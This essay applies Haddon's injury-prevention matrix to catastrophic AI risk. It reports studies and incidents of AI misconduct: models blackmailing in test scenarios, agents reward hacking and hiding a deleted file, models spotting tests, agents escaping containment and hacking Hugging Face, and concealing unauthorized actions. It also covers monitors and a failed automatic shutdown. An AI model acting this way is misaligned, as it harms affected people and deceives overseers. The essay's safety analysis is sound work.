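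AI could weaken both kinds of influence by taking over human labor and thinking. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply may lose business to one that does not, and a government may face similar pressure from rival states. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in another more likely, since economic power helps shape laws and public opinion. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI system that plots against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

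The three rows of the matrix are hard to apply to gradual loss of control. Chin writes that it has no single defining event, but still has to enter one in the pathway, and chooses the displacement of human labor by AI. That would take years, during which a job program would be an event measure for people already displaced and a pre-event measure for everyone else.

Another way is to set a threshold. Bernardi and colleagues discuss a similar case, loss of control to AI decision-makers, and define the initial harm as AI alone making high-stakes decisions on a large scale, without effective human oversight. That restores a before and an after, but somebody has to decide what "large scale" and "effective" mean, and a society might recognize the threshold only after crossing it. An analyst could also treat each handover as a small event, such as a bank letting an AI system approve loans. The matrix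 for each handover would be easy to fill in, but most would show little harm, because the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from all the handovers combined.

The matrix's columns fit this case better than its rows. Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of intervention. Preventing AI systems from gaining too much influence works on the carrier, strengthening human influence works on the host, and keeping whole social systems aligned with human interests works on the environment. The fourth, measuring how much influence people still have, supports the other three. A single row of three cells may therefore be the most accurate version of the matrix here.

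Unlike a stolen password or a rogue AI system, AI that performs useful work is an agent people want. Chin concludes that this risk is hard to manage upstream because the hazard is largely desirable, and that most of the effort would have to go into shaping how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are still met.

A slow build-up can also end in a sudden crisis, and then the ordinary matrix applies again. Chin's example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American stock indices plunged and rebounded within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion in market value. One large sell order and the algorithms that reacted to it set off the fall, but it had taken years for so much trading to shift to algorithms. If the crash is the event, those years are a long pre-event phase in which exposure grew.

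In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that disempowerment would proceed smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that major technologies have tended to provoke. People also act on what they expect, so a rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail. The prospect of very powerful AI could likewise set off a social upheaval before such AI exists. Events might then branch, reverse or stop suddenly.

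If Jedlička is right, there would be events after all, such as a general strike or a constitutional crisis, and an analyst could draw up a matrix for each. His historical parallels make resistance plausible, but he calls them mainly heuristic, and they don't show that it would succeed. Striking workers have leverage because their employers need them, and AI would reduce that need.

### The same moment can fall into different phases

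The grid attack and loss of control each include an event, but different people will pick different moments as the event. Suppose an AI system copies itself out of its developer's data center and some weeks later cuts off a city's power. The city's hospital has enough fuel for three days. The developer will pick the copying, the power company the power cut, and the hospital the moment its fuel runs out, because each prepares for the moment that threatens it.

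| What happens | Developer (event: the escape) | Power company (event: the blackout) | Hospital (event: its generators stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests the system in isolation | Pre-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| The system copies itself to outside computers | Event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| Data center owners shut down some of the copies | Post-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
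| A surviving copy cuts off the power | Post-event | Event | Pre-event |
| The hospital's generators run out of fuel | Post-event | Post-event | Event |
| Crews restart the grid | Post-event | Post-event | Post-event |

The developer would call the hunt for escaped copies damage control, but for the power company it is prevention, because its customers still have electricity.

An analyst comparing spending across organizations has to use the same event for all of them. Haddon judged measures by how much they reduce harm to society, which is a reason to choose the first serious harm to people outside the developer, in this example the blackout. Much of what AI companies call incident response then becomes pre-event work. A developer still has good reason to build its own matrix around the escape, because it can do far more about an escape than about a hospital's fuel supply.

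Many AI models refuse to help with a cyberattack, and the phase a refusal belongs to also depends on what counts as the event. If the event is the blackout, a refusal is a pre-event measure, because it makes hostile commands less likely to reach the grid. If the developer counts each malicious request as an event, the refusal belongs to the event phase, because the request has already arrived and the model's answer determines what comes of it. The phase doesn't depend on when the developer trained the model to refuse, just as a steering column's phase doesn't depend on when the factory fitted it.

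An AI system may also face such a decision without any attacker. For example, an AI agent that manages a power grid could meet its cost target by leaving a poor district without power. If it decides against this, it does so at the critical moment but before anyone is harmed. Haddon's matrix puts brakes in the pre-event row for the same reason, since a driver who brakes in time prevents the crash. An AI system's choice in a crisis is therefore usually the last pre-event measure, and the event phase begins only if that choice goes wrong. So the complaint that alignment dwells too much on the moment of crisis is mainly about how to divide effort within the pre-event row, between this late decision and earlier limits on what AI systems exist and what they can reach.

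### One system in several columns

An AI system can fill several roles in the matrix at once, unlike a car, which is always separate from the road. For the city's residents, the AI system that manages the grid is part of the environment, like the power lines. If intruders hijack it, it becomes a host, and when it passes on their commands, it is also a carrier. If it cut off the power to pursue its own goal, its abilities would be the agent.

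*Understanding AI Harms*, an overview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives the example of hackers taking over a self-driving car and crashing it into a building. In this case, the AI system in the car is both the harmed and the harming entity.

This overlap can make a system look better protected than it is. Suppose a power company uses one AI model to detect intruders, block dangerous commands and plan the restart after a blackout. These measures occupy three cells, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the model may be able to defeat all of them. Safety researchers call it correlated failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

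Injury researchers faced a milder form of the problem with automated vehicles, where software does some or all of the driver's work. In *Edge conditions and crash-avoidance roles*, Ryerson, Miller and Winston called for a modified Haddon matrix because human and machine would share the task of preventing a crash. For cars whose driver must stay ready to take over, they divided each factor into conventional and automated parts.

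For cars that need no such driver, Ryerson, Long and colleagues (2019) combined the matrix with the Swiss cheese model in *Safety at the edge*. In that model, devised by the psychologist James Reason, each layer of protection has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Their version has six layers: the human, the vehicle's software, its hardware, the communications network, the roads and the social environment. Each cell holds a countermeasure, and neglecting one leaves a hole that another layer may still cover. Because the layers share responsibility, they write that the scheme has to move toward "a continuum instead of a matrix".

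Many of the holes that concern them are assumptions nobody has examined. Engineers designed early airbags for people who sat upright and were the size of an adult man, and the bags killed children and shorter women in the front seat. Manufacturers kept installing them until research had identified the cause and several professions had worked together on a remedy. The airbag, a measure from the event row, had become a source of injury, as a protective AI system might if its designers misjudged the conditions it would meet. Ryerson, Long and colleagues offer their matrix as a source of scenarios for testing vehicles, but do not report testing whether it uncovers dangers that engineers would otherwise miss.

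Nobody appears to have published a Haddon matrix for catastrophic harm from AI. The nearest use outside transport is in computer security, where a Triaxiom Security blog post, *What is the Haddon Matrix and How Does it Relate to Security?*, recommends the matrix for preventing data breaches. Chin's analysis is closer in subject but has no columns for host and environment. The matrices here for the grid and for loss of control are therefore untested, and another analyst could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

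### The causal chain from development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues have a more developed scheme for AI that follows a harm through five steps. Someone develops an AI capability. The capability diffuses, meaning it becomes available to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm. The use leads to an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. One kind of intervention precedes each step.

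Bernardi and colleagues' main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends messages tailored to particular people to trick them into giving access to a computer system. In this case, the criminal uses a new general-purpose model to write the messages automatically, and the target is an arms manufacturer. The measures they list for development and diffusion are general, not specific to this case.

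| Step | In the example | Kind of intervention | What it could involve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write convincing messages | Development | Not building the harmful capability, or making the model more likely to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Diffusion | Releasing the model in stages, removing customers who break the rules |
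| Use | The criminal has the model write the messages and sends them to staff | Avoidance | Making staff names and contact details hard to find |
| Initial harm | The criminal gains access to secret files | Defense | Training staff, flagging suspicious messages, letting only a few people open the files and only with others' approval |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files, then copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die | Remedy | Planting false documents among the real ones, giving experts less reason to work for that state |

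If the event is the arrival of a message in an employee's inbox, the chain's development, diffusion and avoidance stages belong to Haddon's pre-event phase, defense to the event phase and remedy to the post-event phase. Splitting the pre-event phase into three stages is useful for AI because different organizations control them. A developer decides what to build and whom to serve, while the arms manufacturer decides whether to publish its staff directory.

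However, the chain does not separate host, agent and environment. Staff training and automatic warnings both count as defense, although training changes people and warnings change their surroundings. An analyst who used only the chain might stop after listing a training course. With the matrix's columns, the analyst would also look for measures that do not rely on employees' vigilance. Such passive protection has tended to work better in preventing injuries.

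Bernardi and colleagues classify a measure by when it takes effect, as Haddon did. The company plants false documents before the theft, but they help only once a foreign state is relying on them. The threat of punishment counts as avoidance because it is meant to deter the next attempt, even though courts punish criminals after the harm.

Like Haddon's phases, the steps are also relative. Bernardi and colleagues say a real case has a huge number of causal steps, which analysts can map onto the chain in several equally valid ways. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account of the scheme, illustrates this with a version in which the criminal wants money. In that version, the initial harm is the theft of someone's login details, and the remedies include insurance and compensation for the victims.

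The chain fits less well when nobody is misusing AI. Bernardi and colleagues note that some losses of control may have no "user", and they suggest the broader term "operation". For AI decision-makers, they propose that government agencies could remove harmful systems from critical positions, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. This remedy works only if people still control the agencies. If the agencies themselves had come to depend on AI decision-makers, they would be unable to carry it out.

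Medical researchers describe a similar chain for AI in health care in *From model failure to system harm* (2026). It runs from a weakness in the data or design to a faulty output, then to the way staff respond to that output, a change in treatment and finally harm. Each stage includes a point at which people can interrupt the process. The chain of Bernardi and colleagues has no counterpart to the third stage, in which a clinician accepts, questions or ignores the output. Real cases can skip or repeat stages.

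### Bow-tie analysis

Safety engineers often use a bow-tie diagram for the same purpose. They write one event in the middle, such as "an intruder controls the grid's switches". They draw a line to it from each possible cause on the left, such as a stolen password, a flaw in purchased software or a bribed employee. They draw lines from it to consequences on the right, such as a short blackout or a wrecked generator. They then mark every safeguard on the line it blocks, so prevention is to the left of the event and recovery is to the right.

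Unlike a matrix, a bow tie shows which cause each safeguard stops. Staff training against phishing blocks the line from the stolen password but not the one from the flawed software, and that second line could stay open even if the matrix's pre-event row were full. The matrix is better for finding safeguards nobody has thought of yet, because its columns cover the host and the surroundings as well as the attack.

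Both methods need a central event, so they suit the grid attack but fit gradual disempowerment badly. Neither includes probabilities in its basic form. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adopts an older engineering definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An analyst can estimate likelihoods for parts of the grid attack from past intrusions and blackouts, but there are no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control of an AI system to count.

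## Whether alignment work is aimed at the moment of crisis

When an AI system faces a choice that could lead to disaster, its decision is usually the last chance to prevent the harm. Critics of alignment can object that researchers give this late decision too much attention. Set out as an argument, the charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Much alignment work trains and tests what a model does in a high-stakes choice.
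2. By the time the model makes that choice, earlier conditions have largely fixed the outcome.
3. Effort elsewhere would therefore prevent more harm.

Since about 2015, writers on self-driving cars have had a similar dispute over whether to study how a car should crash or how to keep it from crashing.

### The precedent of self-driving cars

That dispute grew out of the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A self-driving car could face a similar choice if five pedestrians ran into the road and it could miss them only by swerving into someone on the sidewalk. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put such cases on a website, the Moral Machine, and asked visitors what the car should do.

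Nyholm (2023) explains in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that they had a practical reason for asking. They thought self-driving cars might become much safer than ordinary ones, but people would have to accept them first, and might refuse if the cars made choices they found wrong. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would always put their occupants first, but he retracted the statement after an outcry.

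*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Basl and Behrends, 2020) objects that this approach misunderstands how engineers build such cars. Much of a car's software learns from examples, so someone has to decide what share of the examples should show unavoidable crashes. The paper imagines two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One would devote half the examples to crashes, because it is so important that the car act rightly in them. The other replies that such crashes are rare, and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or lead it into crashes more often. If that is right, both programmers should prefer a car that has learned to avoid getting into these situations, even if it would sometimes swerve into the larger group.

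Suppose a fleet has 1,000 fatal crashes a year, and in ten of them the car could choose whom to hit. Perfect choices might save 20 or 30 lives. If training the cars to make those choices made fatal crashes 5 percent more common, there would be about 50 more each year. Basl and Behrends argue that engineers cannot design a car's behavior in one situation without affecting its behavior in others. They offer no measurements and don't endorse either way of training a car.

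In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) starts from the mathematics a self-driving car is likely to use, a partially observable Markov decision process. The car's sensors never capture the full state of the road, so it estimates probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected reward, giving later rewards less weight. It then updates its estimates from what happens and chooses again. The trolley problem instead assumes a single decision whose results are known in advance. To teach a car the right answer, engineers would also have to specify that answer, and philosophers don't agree on one. Roff thinks the puzzle distracts from design choices with wider effects, such as how the car weighs competing objectives.

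The critics also point to what happens before the dilemma. Lundgren (2020), in *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, quotes an engineer who said that facing such a case would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier". Nyholm recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison, given a similar puzzle about whom to rescue with a single lifeboat, refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. The first death in a self-driving car, in 2016, involved a sensing failure rather than a moral choice. According to Nyholm, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky.

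Another alternative to crash ethics, besides keeping a car out of every crash, is to make crashes less severe. Lundgren notes that a roundabout normally has more collisions than a four-way intersection, but most are minor, while those at intersections are often severe. A planner may therefore accept more crashes in order to reduce deaths.

Nyholm's verdict is milder than Roff's. He grants that real crashes involve uncertainty and legal responsibility, which trolley cases leave out. He also reports the philosopher Geoff Keeling's defense, which compares the cases to the ideal gas law. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it helps physicists think about gases, and an unrealistic dilemma may likewise help people work out what they value. Nyholm concludes that researchers should use such cases as one method among several. On this view, studying the cases was reasonable, but they received too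 much attention.

Only part of this criticism applies to AI. A car in a trolley case has no good option, but a model that could blackmail someone can decline, and hardly anyone disputes that it should. Disagreement among philosophers is therefore a smaller obstacle. The worry that training for rare emergencies does little to improve behavior elsewhere also applies to AI, and researchers can test it.

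### What alignment researchers test

The best-known crisis test comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The study, of what Anthropic called agentic misalignment, put AI agents in fictional dilemmas where they could get their way by doing something plainly wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by Anthropic researchers, reproduces part of one scenario. The model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. The messages reveal that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept being wiped, raise concerns with management, or threaten to expose him.

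In the test scenario, models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic's later summary, quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*, gives a rate of up to 96 percent for Claude Opus 4. That figure doesn't estimate how often the model would blackmail in normal use, because the scenario gave it a strong goal and a convenient threat. The exercise was also partly a demonstration. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying its point was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers.

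Other tests look at much less dramatic conduct. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks Gray Swan calls ordinary. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent earns a good score without doing the job properly. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

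Cheating rates varied widely among the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, while an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 percent. This spread suggests that cheating on these tasks is not inevitable and that developers' choices matter a lot.

The usual reason for testing low-stakes behavior is that it may predict high-stakes behavior, the inference in the title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. An Anthropic study from August, mentioned in InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), offers some support, since models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. That result links the two kinds of behavior, but it doesn't measure how much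 a model that cheats in 8 percent of ordinary tasks would misbehave in a crisis.

Most of the misbehavior that users notice is also far from a crisis. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. About 43 percent involve overeagerness, 17 percent involve destructive actions, and only 3.4 percent describe severe harm. The reports are unverified, an AI model sorted them, and a catastrophe could still come from a kind of failure users rarely see. But researchers who studied only blackmail and sabotage would miss most of what goes wrong today.

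Some alignment research has little to do with a model's choices. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method for confining knowledge with both good and harmful uses to parts of a model that developers can switch off. It also lists a benchmark for finding blind spots in the systems that monitor AI agents. The first premise is therefore true of the most publicized tests but less accurate for the field as a whole.

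### How much earlier conditions settle

What happens before an AI agent makes a choice can greatly change that choice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

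After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of the AI agents that saw it still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent also cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen nothing. A company that runs teams of AI agents might therefore prevent more cheating by keeping bad examples out of the shared record than by correcting each agent afterwards.

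Another early condition is a warning beforehand, which takes very little effort. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest version listed the forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when warned. The models also shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the systems that ran the test. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar experience with five models on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the models would not admit cheating when asked.

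Conditions also determine how much damage a bad choice can do. InternetUA describes how AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a controlled test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The same cheating would have harmed nobody if the agents had been unable to get out of the test. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorized actions online during a British safety evaluation. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems without permission.

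Still, "largely fixed" is too strong. A third of Vaid's AI agents cheated without seeing a bad example, so some of the tendency came from the models themselves. Gray Swan's tests used the same scenarios for every model, yet the rates ranged from under 1 percent to over 60 percent.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premise were true. Expected harm is roughly the number of dangerous situations, times the chance that the AI system chooses badly in each, times the damage a bad choice does. Halving any of these halves the harm, so effort does the most good on whichever one it reduces most proportionally. Working on an earlier cause isn't automatically better, as Haddon argued about drunk driving.

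### Training as vehicle design

Defenders of alignment can go further and argue that it is unlike driver education, which works on people one at a time and has done little to reduce crashes. A developer trains a model once and then copies the result into every instance that customers use. Customers don't have to do anything, so for them alignment is a passive measure, more like a factory-installed steering column that works at the moment of impact.

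On this view, the crisis scenarios are like crash tests. A carmaker expects few of its customers to drive into a wall, but it runs the test to learn how the car performs under extreme stress and to compare designs. Blackmail scenarios could be useful in the same way even if no model ever gets the chance to blackmail an engineer.

I think the comparison with vehicle design answers the complaint that alignment acts too late.

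However, copying a model also copies any flaw in it, so the copies may fail together.

The comparison with crash tests is weaker, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which a car normally can't. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had recognized that it was in a test. The car industry has a precedent in Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and Lundgren warns that manufacturers might similarly design self-driving cars to pass a driving test rather than to drive well.

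Developers can look for such recognition in the reasoning a model writes down, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

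Nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to seize power, so developers can't test for that situation the way carmakers use crash tests to reproduce the forces of a real crash. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which going rogue could succeed "dangerous inputs." A developer who relies on a model's motives needs them to hold in those situations, but has to judge them from safer ones. Carlsmith treats limiting the options an AI system has as a separate task from shaping its motives.

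Even a perfect score on a realistic test can't rule out rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. Lundgren cites an estimate, consistent with this rule, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At the same confidence level, 1,000 clean runs of a model rule out only misbehavior rates above about 0.3 percent. If its copies faced a million similar choices, up to about 3,000 bad ones would still be consistent with the test.

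### Whether the training carries over

The value of alignment training therefore depends on whether it changes behavior in situations the developer didn't train or test for. Kutasov and colleagues examined this with the 2025 scenarios. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models could not have read about them.

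The researchers first asked why Claude 4 models had blackmailed anyone. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, without the tools an AI agent uses to act. The researchers think that where this training left a gap, the model fell back on patterns from its initial training, which included science fiction about AI systems that behave badly. In one check, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

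They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining very similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
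| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the model about 10,000 examples of good behavior in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Explaining the reasons for good behavior helped far more. In the most efficient training, Claude gave thoughtful advice to users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and no AI was in a crisis. Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers.

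The difference was clearer on a broader automated audit of the model's conduct. Training on lookalike scenarios improved scores in those scenarios but did not reduce misbehavior on the audit, where the model trained on advice did best. Kutasov and colleagues call the lookalike approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Their example from a released model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Because of this and its ability to recognize tests, Sonnet 4.5's perfect score has very little value as evidence.

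Two other training methods also generalized. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well, many about events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In one experiment, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises produced a smaller gain, even though the model never needed the tools.

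These are good results, but Anthropic tested its own models, mostly the small and medium-sized ones, with its own scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They say that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide further evidence that fixes can carry over. They had AI systems devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the systems had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But each problem already had a public benchmark,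 so the study provides little evidence about failures that nobody has yet learned to measure.

Lindsey reports that, outside the laboratory, Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents are a reason for caution, but they don't show which training failed to carry over or how often that happens. Lindsey also writes that Anthropic increasingly needs research on models' inner workings to anticipate how its training will shape their alignment, which suggests that Anthropic can't yet predict this well enough by other means.

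How much training reduces misbehavior depends on how widely it carries over. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22 percent of dangerous situations, and training cuts that to 1 percent wherever it carries over. If it carries over to a share *g* of all such situations, the overall rate is 22 − 21*g* percent. That is 11.5 percent when *g* is one half and 3.1 percent when *g* is nine tenths. In the second case, about 70 percent of the remaining misbehavior comes from the tenth of situations that the training didn't reach, so even perfect behavior in the other nine tenths would lower the rate only to 2.2 percent.

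### The version of the charge that survives

The broad charge that alignment works at the wrong point in the causal chain fails, because a measure can act late and still prevent a great deal of harm. Also, the training that worked best taught the model to reason about other people's problems, not to handle crises, much as one of Basl and Behrends's two programmers would train a car on ordinary driving instead of crashes.

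There is a good case for the narrower criticism that training a model on copies of the crisis test is a poor way to make it safe and makes the test unreliable. A developer who then gives the model more access because of a low score is relying on the model's choice at the moment of crisis, with little idea of what it will choose in a situation nobody tested.

Limits on what an AI system can reach don't depend on that prediction in the same way. If a model has no connection to a power grid's controls, it can't use them to cut off the power, whether or not its training carried over. A capable system may find a way around such limits, as the AI agents that reached Hugging Face did. But limits can still work where training has failed, which is a reason to fund both even when the model's test scores are excellent.

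## Reducing exposure before an AI system can do harm

Exposure means how much of a hazard exists and how much contact people have with it. The first five strategies on Haddon's list mostly reduce one of these. If we define the event as the first serious harm to people outside the developer, all the measures below belong to the pre-event phase, well before an AI system makes its final choice.

| Haddon's strategy | Measure for AI | Main cost |
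|---|---|---|
| Prevent the creation of the hazard | Pausing training, capping capability | Benefits arrive later or not at all |
| Reduce its amount | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training data | The model knows less that is useful |
| Prevent its release | Guarding the model against theft, releasing it in stages | Security work, delayed sales |
| Modify the rate of release | Waiting before a new model helps build the next one | Slower research |
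| Separate hazard and host | Training without internet access, narrow permissions | The model can do less of the work people want |

### Pauses

OpenAI interrupted its work more than once in 2026. After its AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restarted them one by one as it secured them. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

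One reason was an upcoming model called Astra, which OpenAI had concluded by September met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines that threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

On September 20, OpenAI began a broader pause, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. A research model that was supposed to be offline had found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown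 failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment. Abandoning that model is the closest match here to Haddon's first strategy. The pauses only postponed a hazard, so their value depends on how OpenAI used the time. It isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring.

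Anthropic made a similar trade. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and assigned more staff to security. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). That number doesn't show how many were serious. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. If so, nearly all the benefit comes from the repairs.

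### Limits on capability

A limit on AI capability lasts until developers meet some condition, rather than ending on a set date as a pause does. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's abilities improve.

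Altman and Brockman give a reason for limits that applies even if alignment succeeds. They warn that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On that view, good training can't fully replace a limit, because people might be unable to check or correct a system they don't understand.

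Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, has proposed basing a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is (*p*₁*p*₂⋯*p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that gave each correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

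Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Models can also learn to cheat for rewards during this training, so the limit might shift effort to a riskier method.

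Substitution is probably a bigger problem here than in suicide prevention. Unlike a person in a brief crisis, a company has months to find another way to improve its models and a strong financial reason to do so.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may devote to AI research. He is skeptical of rules that block a model at some capability threshold unless safety has kept pace, because the science of risk assessment can't yet settle disputed cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, as an aspiration, and acknowledges that matching the rigor of those used in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Until developers can do that, someone will have to decide on incomplete evidence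 whether a model may pass a limit.

### Waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow the use of AI models to build better ones, but he rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

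Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", one of Haddon's examples of modifying the rate at which a hazard is released. A control rod keeps a reactor's reaction from running faster than the operators can manage, but it doesn't remove the fuel.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Two analyses estimate how much time waiting periods of different lengths would gain. Lifland's gives median estimates, and Gould and Bostock's (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looks at a later milestone than Lifland's.

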